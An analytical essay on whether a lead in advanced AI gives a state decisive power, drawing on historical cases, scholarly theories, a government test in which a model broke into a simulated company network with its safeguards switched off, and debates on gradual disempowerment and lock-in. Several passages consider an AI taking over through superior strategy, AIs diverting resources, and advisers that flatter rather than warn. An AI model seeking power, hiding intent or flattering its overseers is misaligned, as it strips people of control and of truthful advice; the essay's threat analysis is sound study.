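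Even fairly good intelligence produces many false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose that one in ten rising rivals would gain a dangerous lead, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm about 80 per cent of those rivals and 20 per cent of the others. For every 100 rivals, they would raise 8 true alarms and 18 false ones, so fewer than a third of the alarms would be correct.

Acting on such an alarm can still be sensible. In this example, a government that acts on every alarm acts 26 times to prevent harm in 8 cases, so acting is worthwhile if the harm prevented in a true case is more than 3.25 times the burden of acting once. Testing a model before release, or guarding a data centre better, could easily meet that condition. A preventive war is much less likely to, because a mistaken war may do as much damage as the danger it was meant to prevent.

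In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend precautions that would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2027 or 2040. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying either to win the race or to slow it down. These measures take time to build, so a government that waited for the date to become clear could start too late.

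## How much does moving first decide?

A government can prepare well and still reach advanced AI after a rival. How much this matters depends on the size of the first-mover advantage, a gain that goes to the first state to acquire a capability and that later adopters cannot fully recover. For example, a country that builds a new kind of factory a year before others has this advantage if it uses the year to buy the only mine that supplies such factories, but not if others can then build the same factory and sell to the same customers.

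The most extreme first-mover advantage is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would allow world domination. A state might have such a lead and never use it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that whether anyone gained one would depend largely on the speed of the transition. If AI went from human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the front runner would probably complete the transition before the next project began it. If this took decades, several projects would advance side by side.

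A lead can decide the outcome only if it outlasts the time its holder needs to turn the new capability into usable power, and only if the holder is willing to use that power. The follower also needs time for this conversion, which gives the leader longer. Suppose the leader needs a time C₁ to convert the capability, and the follower acquires it L later and needs C₂. The leader then has usable power to itself for:

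L + C₂ − C₁

If the leader and the follower convert the capability into power equally fast, the leader's head start in power is L. If the follower converts it faster by more than L, the head start is negative, and the follower has the power first even though it copied the capability. Moving first decides the outcome only if the leader has enough time and power to do something that later competition cannot undo.

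### The dreadnought and the atomic bomb

Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in February 1906 and had it in service by the end of the year. It carried ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships usually had four. Germany's first comparable ship, *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909. By then, Britain's lead of almost three years had given it four dreadnoughts and three battlecruisers, which were faster but had thinner armour.

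Britain's early dreadnoughts, together with its many older battleships, might have been enough to destroy the German fleet in harbour. Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed the *Dreadnought* through, suggested a surprise attack to King Edward VII, who told him he must be mad. Meanwhile, British firms sold the new type of ship abroad, and Brazil had one from a British yard in January 1910. Britain stayed ahead of Germany and brought 28 dreadnoughts to the Battle of Jutland in 1916 against Germany's 16, but it owed this margin to years of heavier spending. Building the first dreadnought had even reduced the value of its large fleet of older battleships.

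The American atomic bomb shows that the time needed to exploit a lead depends on the goal. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later, quick enough to help end a war Japan was already losing. Defeating the Soviet Union with atomic bombs would have taken far more weapons. The Americans had two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. A team needed about two days to assemble each one, and only about thirty bombers could carry them.

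In May 1949, an American military committee led by General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb three months later, so the American nuclear monopoly ended before the United States had gained the ability to win such a war.

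The Soviet Union needed years to turn one nuclear test into an arsenal. In 1950 it had perhaps five bombs and the United States had about 300. The American lead in usable weapons was therefore greater just after its nuclear monopoly ended than during most of it, and the government still chose not to attack. NSC-68, a policy paper written for President Truman that year, rejected preventive war, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because a first strike might not win the war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had earlier wanted the West to threaten war if Stalin refused international control of atomic weapons.

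Bostrom discusses this episode and argues that an AI might be less reluctant. Human governments dislike large risks, follow moral rules and have to settle internal disagreements, while an AI pursuing a single goal might have none of these restraints. This is a reason to worry about an AI that acts for itself. A government that controls its AI would still have most of these restraints, although it would need to persuade fewer people if machines did the work of soldiers and officials.

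### Small forces against large empires

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the best evidence that a small lead can sometimes be decisive. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. He took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in August 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa. Both men arrived with their weapons ready and intended to use them, and their opponents did not have time to breed horses or make steel.

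Daniel Kokotajlo uses these conquests to argue that someone could take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. He adds Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515. The conquerors had better weapons, but Kokotajlo thinks weapons alone cannot explain the results. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had armed and trained them and then gone home.

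Kokotajlo thinks the missing factor was experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro could follow the example of Cortés, who had also taken a ruler captive. Atahualpa had never dealt with people like the Spanish. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over with somewhat better software, strategy and diplomacy than its opponents, without any miraculous new weapon. He also points out that Europeans conquered much of the world before world economic growth sped up. By this reasoning, AI's weak effects on productivity in 2026 would be poor evidence against an imminent shift in power.

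Kokotajlo's critics object that disease was the main cause of these conquests. *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives smallpox as much credit for the fall of Tenochtitlan as Spanish arms and strategy. In the interior of Africa, disease worked against Europeans, and they made little headway until they had quinine. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that even an empire with a tenth of its former strength should have crushed a few hundred Spaniards. The critics answer that a state that loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its chain of command, so it keeps much less than a tenth of its strength.

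Both sides of this exchange probably assume too many deaths. A common estimate is that central Mexico's population fell by about 90 per cent over the whole sixteenth century. The first epidemic may have killed between a quarter and a half of the population, enough to weaken the empire badly without destroying it. Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, above all from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. His few hundred Spaniards therefore led a large army in a war among American states, which makes their victory easier to explain. Albuquerque's captures are impressive too, but he took ports that his ships could reach and supply, and left the great inland empires alone.

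An AI could look for allies in the same way, offering its help to whichever government or faction was losing. Surprise would be harder to repeat. Kokotajlo contrasts the Incas with Japan, whose government the Dutch had warned about an American fleet before it arrived in 1853. Japan kept its independence and rebuilt its army and industry. Governments today follow each other's AI through published tests, purchases and spies, so they are closer to Japan's position than to the Incas', unless the leading state has kept its most capable system secret.

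### Horowitz and Ding on who benefits

States that invent a military technology often do not gain the most from it. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918. For most of the next twenty years, the air force controlled the navy's aircraft, and many admirals saw carriers chiefly as scouts for battleships. Japan built a separate striking force of carriers and used six of them to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941 with about 350 aircraft.

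Horowitz's theory of how military innovations spread explains this. An expensive innovation that fits existing habits, as the dreadnought did for Germany, changes the ranking of rich powers little. One that requires armed forces to reorganise can give a long advantage to those that manage it. Old and successful forces may then lose ground, because they have more to unlearn. Horowitz judges whether a force can reorganise by its age, how much it spends on experiments, and whether it defines its task by a goal or by a particular way of fighting.

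Training a leading AI model is expensive. Running a copy costs much less, but replacing officers' judgement with a machine's requires a deep reorganisation. Horowitz's theory therefore predicts that a lead in models will be brief where companies sell them to anyone, while a lead in using them could last for years. He similarly argued in a 2018 essay that states would find it hard to keep an advantage in military AI that came from commercial research.

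Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, goes further in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks that great powers rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, across many industries. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, contrasts this argument with the theory of leading sectors, in which a country rises by dominating a few new industries and collecting the profits of being first.

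Ding's cases include the decades before 1914, when Germany dominated the new chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to American firms using machine tools and standardised parts in so many trades, and to American colleges training large numbers of ordinary engineers to work with them. He makes a similar argument about the 1980s, when Japan overtook the United States in making memory chips but spread computers through its economy more slowly.

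The table shows why Horowitz and Ding both expect the lead itself to matter less when it lasts only months. It uses the seven-month lag between American and Chinese models to show how long only the leader would have usable power. A negative figure means the follower has usable power first.

| Follower's conversion time | Leader converts in 6 months | Leader converts in 2 years | Leader converts in 5 years |
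|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 months | −11 months | −47 months |
| 2 years | 25 months | 7 months | −29 months |
| 5 years | 61 months | 43 months | 7 months |

A seven-month lead is small compared with the differences in how long countries take to put AI to use. A country that invents the best AI but needs five years to reorganise its army would finish more than two years after a country that copies the AI seven months later and reorganises in two years. Horowitz would look for that difference inside armed forces, while Ding would look at schools, firms and the number of people who can put AI to work.

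Ding's theory is harder to apply to a short transition. He explains changes in economic power that took decades, and a country could lose a war long before wider use of a technology made it rich. He also gives great weight to trained people, because earlier technologies needed people to install them. An AI that can do an engineer's work supplies part of the skill needed to adopt it. A country with few engineers might then gain power from AI faster than Ding's history suggests, as long as it had enough chips and its organisations let the AI do the work.

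### Breaking into networks

Hacking is the clearest case of an AI capability that needs almost no conversion. It requires no new factories, and a model can start within minutes of receiving instructions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, described the strongest evidence of this in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated company network. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberate way in, so it tested whether a model could find an unintended one. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy's builders modelled likely threats and had the design reviewed.

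*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, without human help, against a network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

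The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so we can be 95 per cent confident that it would succeed on this network at least 78 per cent of the time. The result is much weaker evidence about real networks. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A security team might have noticed the intrusion during those 15 hours and stopped it.

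A government with access to the model could remove its safeguards, as AISI did with OpenAI's help. It could also afford to fail often, because a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 runs at the median price. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the test the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that AI progress had changed the risks for all organisations.

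A lead in hacking would probably be short. AISI found that open-weight models matched the best closed models of four months earlier, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI says the gap was six to ten months in 2025 and cautions that open models may not repeat the large gains of 2026 as quickly. But an attacker needs only days to put the capability to use, so it could use nearly all of a four-month lead.

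Defenders usually need longer than attackers. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that they cannot yet use AI as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker whose AI makes a mistake can try again, but a hospital that lets AI change its systems could be left without them. Software makers had released patches at record rates over the summer, and observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

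By November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which it attributed largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers used weaknesses defenders already knew about. This fits Ding's view better than a first-mover theory, because the harm came from many people using ordinary tools rather than from whoever had the best model. A state with the best model might act more quietly, though, so the public record could understate what such states have done.

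The political value of breaking into a network is also uncertain. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within about six hours. On the morning of the 2022 invasion, Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian army used, but still failed to take Kyiv. An attacker using AI could hit far more targets at once, and the damage would be worst if troops or missiles followed immediately. But to dominate another great power, the attacker would also have to deal with that country's nuclear weapons at sea and with millions of people unwilling to obey.

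Hacking can also shorten a lead. A follower whose AI is four months behind the leader's may still be able to hack into the leader's laboratory and steal its newest model, which would bring L close to zero. So a state has to secure its own companies before it can do much with its lead.

### AI in armed forces

Armies convert AI into power much more slowly than hackers do. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, and the software later grew into a system for choosing targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in 2024 that the American army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could do with about 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. That saving was for one task and took seven years to achieve. NATO bought a version of the system in 2025 after only about six months, but buying a system is only the first step in turning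 it into military power.

In Ukraine, AI guides some drones over the last stretch of their flight, when jamming often cuts the link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that this could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The software runs on small, cheap chips. A seven-month lead in the largest models therefore helps little here, and an army gains more by mass-producing the drones and training people to use them.

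Other uses depend more on the best models. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened a service based on Google's Gemini to about three million staff, mainly for office work such as research and drafting. Every improvement in a model's judgement might help with planning a campaign or analysing intelligence, and a headquarters can replace the model without replacing its tanks. A state with the best AI could make better decisions within months, but it would still have to carry them out with its existing forces.

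### Could a research lead feed on itself?

AI can help build better AI, so a small lead in it might grow in a way that earlier military leads did not. Britain's dreadnoughts and the first atomic bombs could not help design the weapons that came after them.

Whether the leader's advantage grows depends on how the difficulty of further progress changes. Suppose that AI's ability, by some measure, doubles in the first six months, and that a follower is on the same path seven months behind. If each doubling takes a fifth less time than the last, because better AI speeds up the research, the leader's AI is 2.3 times as capable as the follower's after seven months, 11 times after two years, and about 100 times after 28 months. At this rate there would be infinitely many doublings by month 30, so progress must meet some limit before then.

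If each doubling instead takes a quarter longer than the last, because the easy discoveries come first, the same seven-month lead gives a shrinking advantage. The leader's AI is 2.2 times as capable as its rival's after seven months, but only 1.6 times after 28. The AI may be doing much of the research in both cases, so both involve feedback. They differ in whether the AI speeds up research faster than the research gets harder. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to fits either case, because a single speed-up does not show whether the next doubling will be quicker.

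Even in the faster case, the follower reaches each stage seven months after the leader. The lead also grows in months only if something slows the follower down. If the follower had fewer chips and moved at 80 per cent of the leader's speed, it would reach the leader's 28-month stage at month 42, doubling the lag to 14 months. The leader could lengthen the lag further by keeping its best models to itself, but a follower that stole a model would close the gap again.

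A leader whose AI was a hundred times as capable as anyone else's for 14 months would be in a stronger position than the first mover in any of the historical cases among great powers. But it would have little time for rebuilding, since its stock of robots and machinery would grow only about 2.2-fold in that time if it doubled every year. The leader could gain decisive power that quickly only by means that need few new machines, such as hacking, persuasion or much better strategy. Kokotajlo's conquerors relied on the same advantages. Nobody knows how far AI could exceed human skill in these areas. A small army might lose even with perfect strategy, or win with much less if its opponents were divided.

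The leading state would also have to notice its lead and decide to use it within those months. In 1945 the American government owned the bomb and had years to debate what to do with it. Today private companies own the leading models and usually want to sell them. OpenAI gave AISI an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra to test from 10 to 13 November and put the model on the market, with its safeguards on, about a week later.

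## Does selection resume once the transition is over?

If no state turns its lead into lasting control, several will still be competing after the transition, with no set end to the competition. A short transition may therefore only postpone selection. Governments that kept people in their armies and offices throughout the transition could still lose to more automated rivals a century later.

### Why states have served people

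*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have treated people well partly because they could not manage without them. Governments needed workers to tax, and soldiers and officials to carry out orders. To get skilled workers and willing soldiers, they paid for schools and extended political rights. Even dictators depend on security forces whose members may refuse to shoot. The Romanian army changed sides in December 1989, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell within days.

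AI would weaken governments' dependence on their citizens. If AI did most of the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits. Automated police would not mutiny, and AI surveillance might let governments stop protests before they began. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might struggle to understand them, let alone challenge them.

The closest existing case is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that such a state can buy the loyalty of its army and elites, while citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. This is only a tendency, since Norway was already a democracy when oil began to enrich its government in the 1970s and has remained one. But Norway still needs most of its citizens to work, so it can't show how a government would behave if it needed nobody.

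Kulveit and colleagues make two claims that could come true at very different speeds. The first is that rulers who need people less have less reason to treat them well. Rulers could act on this as soon as they had automated their police, even without a foreign rival. The second claim, about selection, is that states that keep relying on people will fall behind. "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not," they warn, but they don't estimate how long this would take.

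David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, extends the argument to democracy. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that Western states had treated people well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best recipe for growth. He agreed when the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that democracy had spread because it was "economically fit", bringing more production, research and military power. He said that once AI does the work, states that give people a real say will probably be at a disadvantage.

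Duvenaud's reason is that people without jobs would depend on state payments and have plenty of time to campaign for larger ones. In Wiblin's highlights from the interview, he predicts that if 30 or 40 per cent of people had that much free time, a state that allowed today's level of civil disobedience would collapse. Governments that suppressed protest would be more stable, and would no longer damage their economies by restricting people's freedom.

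The history supports him only in part. Owen (2016), in *Global power shifts and the future of democracy*, cites studies finding that democracies tend to win their wars and trade more with one another. But Owen also notes that in the 1930s elites in much of the world saw fascism as the best system, and that Singapore, where one party has long ruled, had a slightly higher income per person than the United States in 2014. If competition favours democracy, it does so weakly enough to leave many exceptions, and a reversal might also take decades to show. The prediction about protest is a guess. Pensioners already live largely on state payments and have time to spare, yet they have not made democracies ungovernable.

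### Davidson's reply

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that most citizens could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power if AI systems did what their owners wanted.

His argument depends on only a few people having to agree. He expects a few dominant countries, mainly the United States and China, and a few leading companies, all controlled by dozens of people in total. Each of these people could ask a truthful adviser, far more capable than any human, whether the present course would end in disaster. Leaders who learned they were about to lose everything would have a strong selfish reason to change course. Because they would deal with one another repeatedly, each could punish the others for cheating, and AI could help them reach and monitor agreements.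 Governments could also regulate the companies. And since people would lose power gradually, there would be time to understand the problem and respond.

Davidson does not think the loss of wages would transfer wealth to AI either. Income would go to the human owners of capital. If AIs did earn wages, competition among cheap copies might push their pay down to the price of the computing power they ran on, or governments could tax that pay. He also argues that handing decisions to AI need not be a loss, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that really served them might protect their interests better.

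He therefore thinks extreme concentration of power among a few people is a much more likely outcome. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what people want, is about a tenth as likely as either that outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Davidson asks how strong the pressure to "compete viciously" would be compared with the leaders' interest in keeping control. One measure is how much growth a state would give up by keeping people in charge. If it grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than its rival, its economy would take about 700 years to halve relative to the rival's. A gap of one point would take about 70 years to do this, and a gap of ten points seven or eight. A leader could ignore the smallest gap and leave the middle one to later generations, but might still be in office when the largest had halved the economy's relative size.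 Nobody has measured this gap for AI, and at first it might even favour states that kept people in charge, if AI made expensive mistakes.

### What if there are many developers?

Davidson also gives the strongest case he can against his own view. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies, hundreds of firms that adapt their models, and separate blocs such as the United States, China, the European Union and the Middle East. The AIs do not seek power, but they divert part of what they produce to purposes worthless to people. Anyone who uses more AI still gains relative to other people, even as humanity's total share shrinks. People come to believe that the AIs deserve resources, or that events twenty years away don't matter. Those who disagree use less AI and lose influence. By the end, the AIs keep more than 99 per cent of what they produce.

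Hundreds of officials, executives and owners would have to cooperate to stop this. They would be in no danger of dying, so they would have less reason to try. They would also find it hard to check one another's promises. One country's AI would need to inspect the code and training data of another country's AI before trusting it, but the other country might fear that the inspecting AI would pass on its secrets.

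An agreement is much more fragile when it has more parties. If each party has a 1 per cent chance a year of breaking it, independently of the others, an agreement among three has a 74 per cent chance of lasting ten years, and an agreement among twenty has a 13 per cent chance.

Slow checking also weakens Davidson's point about repeated dealings, because punishment deters cheats only if it comes soon enough. Suppose that each side gains R a year while all hold back, T while it cheats unnoticed, and P once the others find out and everyone races. As in Powell's condition for war, δ is what next year's benefits are worth relative to this year's. If the others need k years to discover the cheating, holding back is the better choice as long as:

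δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If the yearly discount factor δ is 0.9, and each state gets R = 3 a year while the agreement holds and P = 1 a year after it collapses, then how quickly the others must detect cheating depends on how much the cheat gains. The agreement holds if they can detect cheating within about six and a half years when it brings 5 a year, or within one year when it brings 21. A state that gained an unbeatable lead before the others discovered its cheating would escape punishment altogether.

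Davidson then tries to construct the argument for AI that can be fully aligned. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them, and governments might prefer AI that justifies their rivalry, so leaders could end up with advisers that never warn them. He finds this more convincing than he expected but still unlikely, since companies could keep truthful models for their own use.

Under his post, commenters who had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment* questioned whether formal power would remain real. The British tax authority, for instance, still collects revenue in the king's name, though he has little say in how the government spends it. Another commenter replied that English kings lost their power through rebellion and execution. That is largely true of the seventeenth century, but some royal powers fell out of use without a rebellion, such as the power to refuse approval to an act of Parliament,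 which no monarch has used since 1708.

A co-author added that leaders might see the danger and still fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation. Some might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI would take over. In his interview, Duvenaud gives the example of the First World War, which many people could see coming but nobody prevented. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI that helped them organise against the government.

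Davidson's reply is persuasive for a transition that lasts a few years and has two leading countries. It is weaker over longer periods, because the number of capable developers probably won't stay small. Open-weight models have followed the best closed ones within months, so dozens of states might eventually run AI good enough for them to compete.

### Choice in the short run, pressure in the long run

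Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed in 2015 that the importance of choice depends on the length of the period studied. Historians who study a technology closely see people arguing, choosing and making mistakes, while scholars who compare centuries see trends that nobody chose. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that military competition can explain both observations. It has been present everywhere over the long run of history, but a historian who looks closely at a few years will rarely see a war.

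Suppose a state has a 2 per cent chance each year of facing a serious test of its strength, or about one test every fifty years. The chance of at least one test is 6 per cent over a three-year transition, 18 per cent over ten years, 45 per cent over thirty and 98 per cent over two centuries. A government with uncompetitive arrangements could therefore easily survive a short transition without being tested and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

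Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for about two hundred years. He exaggerates when he says the Japanese lost the technology, since lords kept guns and some gunsmiths went on working. But Japan was far behind when American steamships arrived in 1853, and within fifteen years it had a new government intent on modernising. Dafoe calls the earlier choice "time limited", because it lasted as long as stronger foreign powers left Japan alone.

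Dafoe also uses an example from Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government but made electricity expensive. Dafoe says this lasted until the Second World War, but Parliament set up a board to build a national grid in 1926, and much of it was working by the mid-1930s. High costs were apparently enough to force the change in peacetime.

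Dafoe acknowledges that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. If the chance of a serious test fell to 0.1 per cent a year, a state would have only an 18 per cent chance of facing one in two centuries. His argument gives good reason to expect pressure to return if rivals remain and can still hurt one another, but the transition could change both conditions.

### Lock-in

Lock-in, an arrangement of power so stable that later competition cannot change it, would end selection among states. A state with a decisive lead could impose it, or several states could agree to it and have AI enforce the terms. Stefan Torges of Forethought warned in November 2026 that even one person or a small group could gain such a lead by controlling powerful enough AI.

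Past regimes often ended because rulers died, their successors quarrelled or officials changed their minds. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could remove these causes. A government could store an exact record of its goals and have many copies of an AI check one another for changes. They think such an institution could last for millions of years.

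This argument is about what the technology would allow, since no AI-run state exists to test it. For a regime to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, its risk of collapse would have to be about 1 in 95,000 a year, far below the risk of conquest that recognised states have faced since 1945. If such a regime did last, later competition could not correct anything that went wrong during the transition.

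Rival states could also lock in their own institutions while continuing to compete, which would make selection more effective. Elimination normally achieves little because governments change their arrangements before rivals can conquer them. If several states fixed their institutions permanently, even tiny differences between them would add up. A kind of state that grew 0.1 percentage points a year faster than the others would go from 10 to 90 per cent of world output in about 4,500 years.

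### Long rivalry

Kulveit and colleagues' warning fits best in a world where several powers keep competing and none can lock in the outcome. Duvenaud thinks competitive pressure might return late. In Wiblin's highlights, he describes a long period in which goods become cheap and people live in luxury while the machine economy grows. After that economy has doubled enough times, land or energy runs short, and people have to compete with machines for it.

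How long this period lasts depends on the rate of growth. The Earth's land and oceans absorb about 4,500 times as much energy from the sun as people now use, so energy use could double about twelve times before reaching that limit. This would take about 24 years if use doubled every two years, but more than four centuries at 2 per cent annual growth, which doubles use every 35 years. Good land could run short much sooner, while industry in space could postpone the energy shortage.

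States that relied on people might survive this rivalry and still lose most of their influence. Duvenaud compares people in a machine economy with the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison is also somewhat reassuring, because many of those families stayed rich for generations.

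### Winners who change what competition rewards

The states that come out ahead could also change which arrangements help a state to survive. Owen calls this "niche construction", a term from biology. Earthworms, for example, alter the soil they live in, and the altered soil then favours some earthworm traits over others. Powerful states similarly try to create surroundings in which their own kind of government does well. Owen sees this as taking part in evolution rather than escaping from it, because even the strongest state has to adapt its methods to what works.

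By Owen's count, eleven European countries became democratic after democracies won the First World War, mostly without direct force from the victors. Of the eleven, only Finland was still a democracy when the Second World War began in September 1939. Attempts to shape other states can also backfire. Owen cites research finding that Russian efforts to block democracy in Georgia and Ukraine strengthened pro-democracy movements there.

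In Owen's account, China's government uses quieter methods. It has given authoritarian leaders in Burma and Cambodia goods to hand out to their backers. On the UN Human Rights Council, its representatives have promoted rules that make it harder to single out one country for criticism. Both policies make it easier for non-democratic governments to last, though neither eliminates a democracy.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how an agreement can change states' incentives. It restricted members' trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the agreement, so those countries risked losing suppliers and customers. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. States that controlled the supply of chips could similarly sell them only to governments that kept people in command of their armies and courts. This might make those governments more competitive than fully automated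 ones, even if they were less efficient.

Getting states to limit automation would be harder than getting them to protect the ozone layer. Industry soon had substitutes for the banned chemicals, but a state that gave up automated weapons might be giving up its main defence. The winners of the transition would also have to want a rule that rewarded others for holding back, and a state that had won by automating everything would have little reason to.

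### Could selection speed up?

Firms, agencies and AI systems can be replaced while the state around them survives. Turnover is more than a hundred times as fast among American firms as among states. The evidence on agencies is mixed. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of the 175 American federal agencies that existed in 1923 were still there in 1973. David Lewis found much faster turnover among newer agencies, with 62 per cent of those created between 1946 and 1997 gone by 1997.

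The table applies the elimination formula to these figures, assuming all the losses fall on the weaker kind. The rate for newer agencies assumes that the government created them at a steady pace. The rate for AI models is a guess based on how often companies released new ones in 2026.

| Organisation or system | Yearly rate of loss | Time for the fitter kind to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Older American agencies | 0.3% | 1,300 years |
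| Newer American agencies | About 5% | 90 years |
| American firms | 10% | 44 years |
| AI models that last six months on average | 200% | 2 years |

The agencies Kaufman studied disappeared less often than recognised states did before 1945, so organisations inside a state do not always turn over faster than states themselves. AI models clearly do turn over faster than states. If models that wait for a person's approval are slower, and companies replace them sooner for that reason, waiting for approval could disappear within a few years without any state falling or even shrinking. It would disappear in only two years if companies chose models almost entirely on whether they wait for approval, but companies also consider price, accuracy and safety.

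Governments set many of the rules under which this selection takes place. A law requiring human judges can protect their role even if machines are cheaper. The protection lasts only while the government wants to keep the law, and competition with other states is one reason it might repeal it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up cultural evolution by producing and testing many more ideas, though they have no data on how much faster it would be. Dafoe's account of engineering suggests one way this could happen. Aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels so they don't have to crash planes. A government with a good simulation of its economy or army might likewise reject a bad reform before trying it on anyone. No one knows whether AI can simulate a whole society well enough to do this.

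If AI helped governments reform faster, elimination would matter even less, because states would change their institutions too often for conquest to favour one design. Unequal growth could still shift power quickly, but a fast-growing state might soon lose its advantage if its rivals could copy its institutions within a year and had the chips to run them.
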